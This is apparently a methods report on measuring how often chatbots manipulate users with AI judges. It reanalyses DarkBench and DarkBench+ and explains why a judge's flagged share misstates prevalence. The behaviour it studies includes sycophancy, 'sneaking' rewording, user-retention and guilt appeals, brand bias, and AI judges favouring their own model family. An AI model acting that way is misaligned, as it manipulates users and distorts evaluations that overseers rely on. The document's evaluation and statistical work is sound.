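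Suppose C scores higher than the judge on 9 of 100 replies and lower on 6. C's advantage is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.04. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins easily. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.04, which would not remain significant after the correction if the other two comparisons gave the same result. The choice of margin can therefore change the outcome, much as the choice of penalties can change a weighted κ.

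The test's strengths are that it compares the judge and the human raters on the same responses, accounts for sampling error, and requires researchers to state in advance how much accuracy they would trade for savings. It also requires a third rater, so Huang and colleagues, who had only two people per response, couldn't have used it.

The test works badly for rare behaviour. Suppose three raters agree perfectly on 200 replies, 12 of which contain a guilt appeal. A judge that never flags anything matches them on the other 188. Each rater's advantage is 12/200, or 0.06, and 200 replies are enough to show that this is below 0.1. The judge beats all three raters and passes the test with a sensitivity of zero. Reporting the judge's sensitivity would expose the problem, as would using a balanced sample, in which the raters' advantage would be 0.5.

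Poor raters also make the test easier to pass. If three people label at random, their labels predict one another no better than the judge's labels do, so even a judge that labels at random will pass if the sample is large enough. Passing shows that the judge is an acceptable substitute for one of these raters, which is useful only if the raters label well.

It also considers replacing one person on a panel, while most studies use the judge in place of the whole panel for everything outside the test set. A single judge that labels 10,000 replies applies its peculiar standard to all of them, whereas one person's standard affects only a share of the labels and may differ from a colleague's.

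### What DarkBench+ reports

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expanded DarkBench to 10 categories, 24 subcategories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and tested nearly 40 models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash labelled the responses by majority vote. If all three chose different subcategories, the response went to human experts.

The plan for checking these labels is better than most. Three people with experience in AI ethics independently labelled about 23% of the dataset, including at least 20 items from each subcategory. The researchers used Fleiss' κ to measure how well the experts agreed with each other, and Cohen's κ to measure how well they agreed with the models' vote. But the conference paper refers readers to an appendix for the detailed procedure and gives no value for either coefficient, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether the check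 supported the labels.

The 23% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. Twenty items for each of 24 subcategories makes 480, which is 23% of the 2,088 prompts. But nearly 40 models each answered those prompts, so if the experts labelled 480 responses, they checked about 0.6% of what the judges labelled. The judges found anthropomorphization (claims to human traits or experiences) in about 2% of English responses and 4% of Chinese ones, so 20 randomly chosen responses would contain less than one case on average.

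Liu and colleagues also sensibly used the experts' feedback to improve the judges' prompts. There is no mention in the description of a fresh sample for testing the improved prompts. If they calculated the final κ on the items that had guided the revisions, it would be too high for the same reason as the κ of the best of ten prompts.

Separate figures for each language would have been especially useful. The judges flagged one of Google's Gemma 3 models for "sneaking" in 48% of Chinese responses and 76% of English ones. In DarkBench, sneaking means altering the meaning of a user's text while rewording it. The model may behave worse in English, or the judges may be stricter or better at noticing altered meanings in English, or both. Only human labels in both languages could separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues' conclusions about differences between languages depend on which is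 correct.

### Whether several AI judges can replace several people

DarkBench+ relies on a vote among three models, which can reduce false flags. Suppose each model has a specificity of 0.95, so each wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless replies. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two wrongly flag the same harmless reply is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Voting would therefore cut the number of false flags from 50 to about 7.

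That calculation fails if the judges make the same mistakes. If they all flag the same 50 replies, the vote flags those 50 as well. A mixture seems more realistic. For example, all three might flag the same 40 replies in which a user had asked for a clingy character, and each might make about 10 other false flags at random:

| Errors of the three judges | False flags by one judge | False flags by majority vote |
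|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 7 |
| 40 shared, the rest independent | 50 | 40 |
| Fully shared | 50 | 50 |

A majority vote among judges removes scattered errors but keeps the ones most judges share. It can even catch fewer subtle tactics than a single judge would. If three judges each independently catch 80% of guilt appeals, their majority vote catches about 90%, but if each catches only 40% of guilt appeals phrased as jokes, the vote catches about 35% of those.

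A panel is more useful when its members make different errors. The simplest panel is one model that labels everything several times. Morabito and colleagues, for example, ran their classifier three times on each message and took the majority label. This can smooth out random variation in the model's answers, but any error in how the model interprets the instructions will usually appear in all three runs.

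*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that language models can score texts consistently but agree poorly with human raters. Nine people and two small language models scored 300 short texts for quality from 0 to 100, and each model scored every text three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average, an error that averaging more runs would not remove.

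The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is very high for judgements of quality, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. Both judges were small models that are now well behind the leading ones, and the task wasn't manipulation. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how a current judge would do, but they show that near-perfect repeatability isn't evidence of accuracy.

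Rewording the prompt makes a panel of AI judges slightly more varied. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted about 2.5 million chatbot responses into six types for *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a study of how hidden instructions affect refusals. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each response under three versions of the labelling prompt. The three labels were identical for 75.1% of responses, and most of the rest went to a further panel of AI judges. One person then labelled 105 responses without seeing the automated labels. The final automated label matched the person's on 72 of them, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person labelled "safe help", which means declining something unsafe while offering a safe alternative.

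Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements with help from an AI system, and were unusually candid about the human rater's mistakes. Of the 22 disputed "safe help" responses, the written rules supported the rater on 12. Another seven gave information without declining anything, so they didn't meet the definition. The last three depended on what the user had asked, which neither the rater nor the judge could see. With those ten set aside, the judge would still have found only 5 of 17. The rater had also given four responses a different label that didn't fit the written rules. A single human rater is a limited reference, but three versions of the prompt had still not produced a strong judge.

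### Errors that different models share

A panel of models from different companies should do better, because different people built them from partly different data, but there is evidence that they still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

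Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, which could distort a comparison between chatbots. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

Most of that evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. EUDAIMONIA is a closer parallel, because Huang and colleagues published both the judges' agreement with people and their agreement with each other. On flattery, Opus matched the shared human label on 13 of 18 responses, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each matched it on 12. If judges with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, any two of them would agree on about 57% of responses, for a κ of roughly 0.15. On the full set of responses, the judges' actual κ with each other ranged from 0.68 to 0.82.

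Judges this inaccurate can only agree this often if they make largely the same mistakes. The 18 responses may be unrepresentative, and the judges' true accuracy could be higher. But if these figures are roughly right, a vote among models from three companies would mostly confirm a standard for flattery that the human raters did not share.

For engagement hooks, by contrast, the judges' κ values with each other were as low as 0.38, although people agreed almost perfectly. A vote among the judges might help with this label. An agency could also send every reply on which its judges disagree to a person. It would still have to check a random sample of the unanimous replies, because reviewing only the disputed ones would miss errors that all the judges share.

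People share errors too, but the agency can recruit raters of other ages and backgrounds and ask them for their reasons. A fourth and fifth model may add little new information. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.6, averaging three judges reduces random error only as much as 1.4 independent judges would, and adding more judges can never reduce it more than 1.7 independent judges would.

### The Dawid-Skene model

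A majority vote treats all raters as equally accurate. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more sophisticated method for cases where several clinicians had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the right answers. Researchers now often use it to combine labels from crowdworkers or language models. For yes/no labels, it estimates the prevalence, each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the probability that each item is a true case, without reference labels.

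The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate how often each rater is right, then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is a true case, giving more weight to more accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the estimated prevalence is 10% and each of three judges has an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95. Two of them flag a reply and the third doesn't. The probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the reply is manipulative and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024 if it is harmless. Since harmless replies are nine times as common, the probability that the reply is manipulative is 0.1 × 0.128/(0.1 × 0.128 + 0.9 × 0.0024), or about 86%. With three flags it would be 99.8%, and with one flag about 7%.

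Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. The model has no parameter for shared errors, so agreement beyond what independent errors would produce raises its estimates of the judges' accuracy.

In an extreme case, three judges that always give identical labels assess 1,000 replies, 100 of which are manipulative. Each judge catches 80 of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so all three flag the same 125. The Dawid-Skene model then estimates that the prevalence is 12.5%, rather than the true 10%, and that all three judges are perfect. Labelling more replies won't correct these estimates, because three perfect judges and a true prevalence of 12.5% would produce the same data.

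Adding a person to the panel may not help. Suppose the agency replaces one of the three judges with a human rater who catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones. The two remaining judges still never disagree, so the model treats their shared label as the truth. The person flags only about 73 of the 125 replies that the judges flag, so the model estimates that this rater, the most accurate of the three, misses 42% of manipulative replies rather than 10%.

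Real judges don't agree perfectly, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it is hard to detect. Three raters giving yes/no labels can produce eight patterns of flags, whose frequencies give seven independent values. The model also has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater), so it can often fit the data exactly whether or not the errors are independent, and a good fit is no evidence that they are. A fourth or fifth rater makes some checks possible. Later versions of the model allow for certain kinds of shared error, but researchers have to specify which raters share errors and how.

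A more dependable remedy is to have several people carefully label a random sample of the replies. The agency can then treat those labels as known in the model and use them to estimate each judge's errors, including the errors that the judges make together. In the example above, this would reveal that 45 of the 125 unanimous flags were wrong. However, the agency's estimate would again depend on human labels, which the panel of AI judges was supposed to avoid.

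## Why a percentage from one classifier is weak evidence of prevalence

Suppose the agency's AI judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, like the human raters in the earlier example of rare behaviour. If 100 of 10,000 farewell replies (1%) are manipulative, the judge flags 80 of those and 495 harmless ones. The total is 575 flagged replies, or 5.75%, nearly six times the true share. Only about 14% of the flags are correct.

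The same calculation works for any classifier:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The first part of the sum is the share of replies that the classifier flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags by mistake. For this judge, the formula gives:

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
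| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

When manipulation is rare, nearly all the replies the judge flags are false positives. An app that manipulates in one reply per hundred does so ten times as often as an app that manipulates in one per thousand, but the shares of replies the judge flags for the two apps differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

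The judge's percentage is correct only when the true prevalence is 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the formula for this break-even point, (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.05/0.25. The percentage is too high when prevalence is below 20%, because false flags outnumber missed cases, and too low when prevalence is above 20%, because missed cases outnumber false flags.

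A judge with low sensitivity can make a common problem look rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge like that flagged 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its specificity, which the study had to assume. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, but a 0% result from such a judge is very weak evidence of how common the defects are.

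### Why a larger sample does not help

If the true prevalence were 1%, a sample of 1,000 replies would typically give the agency an apparent prevalence of 5.75%, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 7.2%. A sample of 100,000 replies would narrow the interval to between 5.6% and 5.9%. This would make the estimate look much more trustworthy, but it would still be about 4.75 percentage points too high.

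The usual confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so it doesn't account for a judge that flags 5% of harmless replies. Labelling more replies with an AI judge takes little effort and narrows the interval without correcting those false positives, which makes it easy to report an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

### False differences between apps

A faulty judge can still show which of two apps is worse if it has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, so people are partly right to defend such a judge as equally faulty for everyone. But it understates the gap between the apps. The difference between their flagged shares is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the agency's judge that factor is 0.75, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5.

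Comparing apps by the percentage of replies flagged is unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose one app's characters speak plainly and another's are theatrical, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies from the plain app and 10% from the theatrical one. If 1% of each app's replies are manipulative, the judge flags 5.75% and 10.7%, so the theatrical app seems nearly twice as bad. Even if the plain app's true rate were 3%, the judge would flag only 7.25% of its replies, and the theatrical app would still look worse despite being less manipulative.

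Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

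One cause of unequal errors is that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. It recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against correct labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that error rates measured on one AI agent's behaviour don't generally apply to another's. That argument is mathematical, and the proposed method has not yet been tested with live judges.

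Even a classifier with a good overall accuracy score can give a misleading percentage. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that did not exist, then varied the follow-up message. An automatic scorer labelled each reply according to whether it made an unsupported claim. Measured against a reference on 288 replies, the scorer's F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of message to 33.3% for another.

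Those two rates come from 1 error in 38 replies and 7 in 21, and a test across all six kinds of message did not rule out chance. A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. Compared with a neutral message, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and that smaller increase could easily have been zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the finding depended on the choice of program, but not which program was right. However, a second reference model also gave 2.3 points, and two other comparisons kept the same direction whichever labels were used.

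### False trends over time

A trend is a comparison between dates, so it can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the agency measures an app in March and September. Between those dates, the share of its replies that are manipulative falls from 2% to 1%, but the judge's developer updates the model and the judge's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.93. The judge flags 6.5% of replies in March and 7.7% in September, so the agency reports an increase even though the true rate has halved.

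Changing a judge's prompt can shift the percentage it reports while hardly changing its accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts for judges that marked answers as accurate or inaccurate. The judges were right 96.6% of the time with a basic prompt and 96.0% with the longest one. But 81% of their errors were lenient (inaccurate answers marked as accurate) with the basic prompt, compared with 52% with the longest. The published counts imply about 330 lenient and 76 strict errors with the basic prompt, and 249 and 226 with the longest. The longest prompt therefore lowered the share of answers that passed by almost two percentage points, although the answers were the same. A shift of that size could hide a real change in a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

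Replacing the judge with another company's model can have a larger effect. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, judges based on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while the ChatGPT judge did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also blocked the labelling of some responses, disproportionately those that were violations. An agency that dropped the unlabelled responses from its total would underestimate how common violations were.

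The agency can detect a change in the judge by running the September judge on the saved March replies. If it flags 8.5% of them instead of 6.5%, it has become stricter. This check doesn't detect a change in the app. If the app's characters became more theatrical over the summer, even an unchanged judge might make more mistakes on the September replies, so the agency would need people to label some of those.

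### DarkBench: one set of responses, three percentages

In DarkBench, Kran and colleagues had three judges label the same responses, so readers can see how much a published figure depends on the judge. They collected one response to each of 660 prompts from each of 14 models, all of which newer models have since replaced. Their headline result is that dark patterns appeared in 48% of the 9,240 conversations.

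DarkBench used three judges instead of one to limit any single judge's bias. However, every rate in its headline chart, for each model and each pattern, is identical to the rate an appendix gives for GPT-4o alone. The 48% average therefore appears to reflect only GPT-4o's labels, although a reader would probably assume that it combines all three judges. The other two judges' averages were lower, at 43% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same figures.

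| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o (headline) | People (reconstructed) | κ with people (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphization | 18% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 0.75, 0.64, 0.69 |
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% | 14% | 0.49, 0.49, 0.44 |
| Harmful generation | 56% | 50% | 55% | about half | 0.98, 0.90, 0.96 |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% | 53% | 0.56, 0.46, 0.42 |
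| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% | 8–9% | 0.57, 0.27, 0.73 |
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% | 67% | 0.62, 0.72, 0.66 |
| All six | 32% | 43% | 48% | 35% | 0.75, 0.70, 0.71 |

Sampling error can't explain these gaps, because the judges labelled the same responses. A conventional confidence interval around the 48% would extend about one percentage point either side, while changing the judge moves the figure by 16 points. The judges' pooled κ values are all between 0.70 and 0.75, so someone who saw only those values would think the judges were about equally good.

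### Reconstructing the human rates

Three people also labelled 1,680 examples, or 280 per pattern if the examples were evenly spread. Kran and colleagues do not report how often these people found each pattern, but their agreement figures are enough to estimate it.

For sneaking, GPT-4o and the human labels agreed on 72% of examples and disagreed on 28%. The paper also reports a Jaccard index of 0.64, which means that 64% of the examples flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both. The disagreements make up the other 36% of flagged examples. At least one of them therefore flagged about 78% of all examples (28/0.36), and both flagged about 50%.

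The last figure, "agreement on yes", was 0.95. If this is the share of human flags that GPT-4o matched (its sensitivity against the human labels), people flagged 50/0.95, or about 52%, of the sneaking examples. Out of every 100 examples, then, both flagged 50, only GPT-4o flagged 25, only people flagged 3 and neither flagged 22.

The column for people in the table above repeats this calculation for each judge and pattern. The paper does not report these rates. They are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by two or three points. The rates for harmful generation are even less certain, because each comes from dividing one very small rounded number by another.

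Two checks suggest that the method works. First, the reconstructed counts give κ values within 0.03 of all the published ones. This confirms the counts, but not that "agreement on yes" means sensitivity, because κ stays the same if the human and judge totals are swapped. Second, all three judges were compared with the same human labels, so their figures should imply the same rate of human yes labels. Reading "agreement on yes" as sensitivity gives rates of 34%, 35% and 36% overall, while reading it as precision gives 31%, 42% and 47%, which can't all be true.

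The overall rate is therefore about 35% according to the human labels, instead of 48%. The headline figures are about right for harmful generation, roughly twice the human rate for brand bias, and about 26 percentage points too high for sneaking. GPT-4o flagged nearly all the examples that people labelled as sneaking, but it also flagged more than half of the examples in that category that people labelled as free of it.

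The paper doesn't report how often the three human labellers agreed or how it combined their labels, and κ for such patterns can be very low, as it was for sycophancy in Li and colleagues' creative-writing study. The written instructions were also broader than the definitions in the main text. For user retention, labellers judged whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, and the instructions didn't mention misrepresentation of its nature, so some of the 67% may be ordinary friendliness. The 35% figure is therefore a better guide than 48% to what people would say about these responses, but it isn't the true prevalence of manipulation in them.

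### When errors cancel out

For sycophancy, the judge with the worst labels produced one of the best percentages. These are the reconstructed counts per 1,000 examples:

| Judge | Flagged by both | Only by people | Only by the judge | Judge's total | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 48 | 2 | 38 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 | 51 | 59 | 86 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 12 | 38 | 117 | 0.73 |

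(Small differences in the totals, and in the number that people flagged, come from rounding.)

Gemini flagged 86 examples per 1,000 and people flagged about 79, but only about a third of Gemini's flags matched a human flag. Comparing only the totals would hide this, because Gemini missed 51 examples that people called sycophantic and wrongly flagged 59 others, so the errors nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o's labels were far better, but its total was further off because most of its errors went in the same direction.

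Whether missed cases and false flags cancel out like this depends on the prevalence in the sample. Gemini caught 35% of the sycophancy that people saw and wrongly flagged about 6% of the other responses, so its errors cancel out when the prevalence is about 9%, which is close to the human rate for these prompts. If people found sycophancy in 30% of another set of responses, a judge with the same error rates would flag only about 15%. If they found it in 1%, the judge would flag nearly 7%.

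The sample probably contained only about two dozen examples that people called sycophantic, so Gemini's error rates are rough estimates. Whatever the exact rates, an agency can't validate a judge by showing that its total matches the human total, because the match may disappear when the agency uses the judge on other responses.

### Whether the rankings hold up

Kran and colleagues acknowledge that κ is low for some patterns but say that "the summary statistics over models and dark patterns remain consistent." If they are right, the benchmark could still show which models behave worse, even if its percentages are unreliable.

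The three judges largely agree on how the models rank by number of dark patterns. All three put the same five models at the top (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) and the four Claude models at the bottom. The rank correlation between any two judges is about 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The claim that the Claude models showed the fewest dark patterns on these prompts therefore doesn't depend on which of the three judges is used.

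The ranking of dark patterns is less stable. The paper names sneaking as the most common, which is true of GPT-4o's labels, but user retention is the most common in Gemini's labels and harmful generation in Claude's. The reconstructed human rates also point to user retention as the most common. Sycophancy is the least common in all three judges' labels.

Rankings of models on a single pattern can also change with the judge. For sneaking, the rank correlation between the Claude and Gemini judges is only 0.66. The paper's discussion of brand bias depends on the judge too. It describes Mixtral 8x7B as having no brand bias, contrasts it with Llama 3 70B, and suggests that the difference may reflect Meta's other products. GPT-4o flagged 8% of Mixtral's responses and 26% of Llama's, but Claude flagged 5% and 7%, and Gemini flagged 6% and 7%. With roughly 110 prompts per pattern, the gaps under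 Claude and Gemini amount to only one or two responses.

Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that people would rank the models in the same order, since judges can share errors. The existing human labels could help test this. If the 1,680 examples were spread evenly across the models, each has 120, enough to estimate its rate of manipulation according to human labellers to within about nine points. That is precise enough to check the gap of about 30 points between the best and worst models, but not to separate models next to each other in the ranking.

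### Whether judges favour their own family

All three judges were also among the 14 models tested, so each labelled some of its own responses. If a judge were more lenient toward its own company's models, error rates would differ between models and distort the comparison.

A raw difference in scores can't establish that a judge favours its own responses, because those responses may really be better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. With several judges, researchers can compare how each one scores the same responses. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has every judge score every model for this reason. DarkBench also has every judge score every model.

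Kran and colleagues report one possible case of favouritism, in which the Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias. The published rates only partly support this. The Gemini judge flagged 14% of the Gemini models' responses, far fewer than GPT-4o did (32%) but slightly more than Claude did (11%). The evidence for favouritism is that the Gemini judge's rate for Gemini models was about 7 percentage points below its rate for other companies' models, while the Claude judge's rate for Gemini models was only about 4 points below its rate for the rest.

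Sneaking gives a more striking pattern. These are simple averages of the published rates for each family:

| Judge | Claude models | Gemini models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 78% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 93% | 14 points |

GPT-4o, which belongs to neither family, puts the Gemini models 14 points behind the Claude models. The gap is much wider with the Claude judge and nearly disappears with the Gemini judge, as expected if each judge favours its own family. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also especially lenient with its own responses. It flagged more sneaking than the Claude judge did for every one of the 14 models except itself.

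But this is the strongest hint of favouritism among the six patterns, and the results for anthropomorphization suggest the opposite. The Claude judge flagged only 15% of the Gemini models' responses for it, while the other two judges flagged 47% and 49%. Both results could come from judges applying different standards for a pattern. Without human labels for each model family, the data can't show whether favouritism or different standards explain the results.

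Other studies make some favouritism plausible. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of responses and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too highly. Earlier Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges from the newer Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to fail responses from their own family, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. An effect of that size could easily change the order of two closely matched models, but it is unlikely to explain why all three DarkBench judges put the Claude models at the bottom, since two of those judges come from Anthropic's competitors.

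### Adversarial prompts and ordinary use

Even if every label were correct, DarkBench's figure would not measure how often dark patterns occur in everyday conversations, because Kran and colleagues designed its prompts to provoke them. In one user-retention prompt, the user describes leaving an abusive relationship and asks, "Could you be my rock through this?" The sycophancy prompts typically present a conspiracy theory or a pseudoscientific claim and invite the chatbot to agree. The researchers describe dark patterns as expected behaviour under such prompts.

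The overall figure also gives the six patterns equal weight, and the rate for each pattern is based only on responses to the prompts meant to elicit it. Real users don't divide their messages equally among requests for friendship, questions about the best chatbot and requests for harmful essays.

The mix of messages can greatly affect the overall rate. Suppose a chatbot fosters friendship in 67% of replies to lonely users who ask for it, and in 1% of replies to everyone else. If 2% of messages come from lonely users asking for friendship, the overall rate is 0.02 × 67% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.3%. If the share is 10%, as it might be on a companion app, the overall rate is 7.6%. The chatbot behaves the same way in both cases, and neither overall rate is close to 67%.

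Rates in ordinary use are not necessarily lower than DarkBench's. DarkBench collects a single response to a single prompt, so it misses pressure that builds up over weeks. It also tests models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, as the researchers acknowledge. A companion app could instruct a well-behaved model to discourage users from saying goodbye, and the benchmark would not measure that app's rate.

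Label errors and unrepresentative prompts need different remedies. Better judges or more human labels would show how often the models produced these patterns on the 660 prompts, but measuring how often users encounter them requires a sample of real conversations. The agency also can't assume that a judge's error rates on the benchmark would hold for that sample. By the reconstructed counts, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 23% of the brand-bias examples that people had cleared. Those prompts asked about AI companies and their products, where mistakes are easy to make. It would probably make far fewer in ordinary chats about recipes or homework.

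### What one classifier can support

A classifier is useful for finding examples. If people read all 575 flagged replies from the start of this section and confirm 80 of them, the agency can say that at least 80 of the 10,000 replies were manipulative under its codebook. The true number could be higher, since nobody has read the 9,425 unflagged replies, but this minimum doesn't depend on the classifier's specificity. It is also enough to refute a company's claim that its app never gives manipulative replies.

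A very high flagged share can show that a behaviour isn't rare in the sample. If careful checks on similar replies put a judge's false-flag rate below 5%, and the judge flags 40% of an app's replies, false flags can't account for most of the flags. If the same judge flagged 6%, it could be that hardly any replies were manipulative.

Comparing two rates is reasonable when the gap between them is large and someone has checked that the judge makes similar errors in both samples. Repeated measurements also need the same judge, prompt and kind of sample each time. DarkBench's finding about the Claude models is fairly strong by these standards because it holds with a different judge, although it would be stronger with rates based on human labels for each model.

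To report a prevalence, the agency would also have to estimate the judge's errors on its own sample and correct for them. Until then, it should describe the percentage as the share of responses the judge flagged. For DarkBench, it could write, "GPT-4o flagged 48% of responses from 14 models to prompts written to elicit six dark patterns, while two other AI judges flagged 43% and 32%."

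## Estimating prevalence from classifier labels and human labels together

The agency's AI judge flagged 575 of 10,000 farewell replies (5.75%) as manipulative, although only 1% were. The agency doesn't know the true figure, but it has the judge's label for every reply and human labels for a few hundred. Several methods estimate prevalence from both sets of labels. They differ in how many human labels they need and what they assume about the judge's errors.

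### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the best-known method in 1978, for screening tests that sometimes misdiagnose people. It starts from the earlier formula for apparent prevalence, the share of replies flagged, and works backwards. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

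Subtracting the false-flag rate (1 − specificity) from both sides and then dividing leaves prevalence on its own:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The agency's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the corrected estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75, or 1.0%. This is exactly right, but a small error in the specificity changes it a great deal:

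| Specificity used | Calculation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.0175/0.76 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.0075/0.75 | 1.0% |
| 0.94 | −0.0025/0.74 | −0.3% |

The last estimate is negative because a judge that wrongly flags 6% of harmless replies should flag at least 6% of any large sample, and this one flagged only 5.75%. Either chance affected one of the measurements, or the agency measured the judge's specificity on replies unlike the ones it is now counting. The agency can report such an estimate as zero, but if it averages corrected figures for twenty apps, it should keep the negative ones, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high.

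Few studies measure a judge's specificity to within one percentage point. Suppose the agency tested its judge on 200 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flagged 10. The standard error of the specificity is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 0.0154. The correction multiplies any error in specificity by (1 − prevalence)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.99/0.75, so the standard error of the prevalence estimate is 0.0203. An estimate of 1% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 percentage points.

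A corrected prevalence estimate can depend heavily on one person's result in the validation study, as a medical example shows. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues use data on 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test correctly identified 208 of 221 infected women and 31 of 32 uninfected ones. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the one false positive in the validation study had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%. With a second false positive, it would have been −1.0%.

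### An interval that counts both sources of error

A confidence interval for a corrected figure has to reflect the sampling error in the flagged share and the sampling error in the judge's measured error rates. Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, use an interval that does both. It builds on this formula for the variance, where n is the number of replies the judge labelled, m₀ is the number of harmless replies in the validation sample and m₁ is the number of manipulative ones:

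variance = [flagged share × (1 − flagged share)/n + (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

If the agency's validation sample also contained 50 manipulative replies and the judge flagged 40 of them, the middle term, for specificity, would make up about 98% of the total. The sensitivity term adds very little because it is multiplied by the square of the prevalence, which is 1%.

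Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts before using the formula, for example by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each group of validation replies. With these adjustments, the agency's interval runs from 0% to 4.5%. The usual interval around the uncorrected figure runs from 5.3% to 6.2%, which is narrower but excludes the true 1%. Having the judge label another million replies would leave the upper end of the corrected interval at about 4.5%, because the extra labels would not improve the estimate of specificity.

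In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while uncorrected ones almost never did except near the break-even point. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. The intervals worked there too but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

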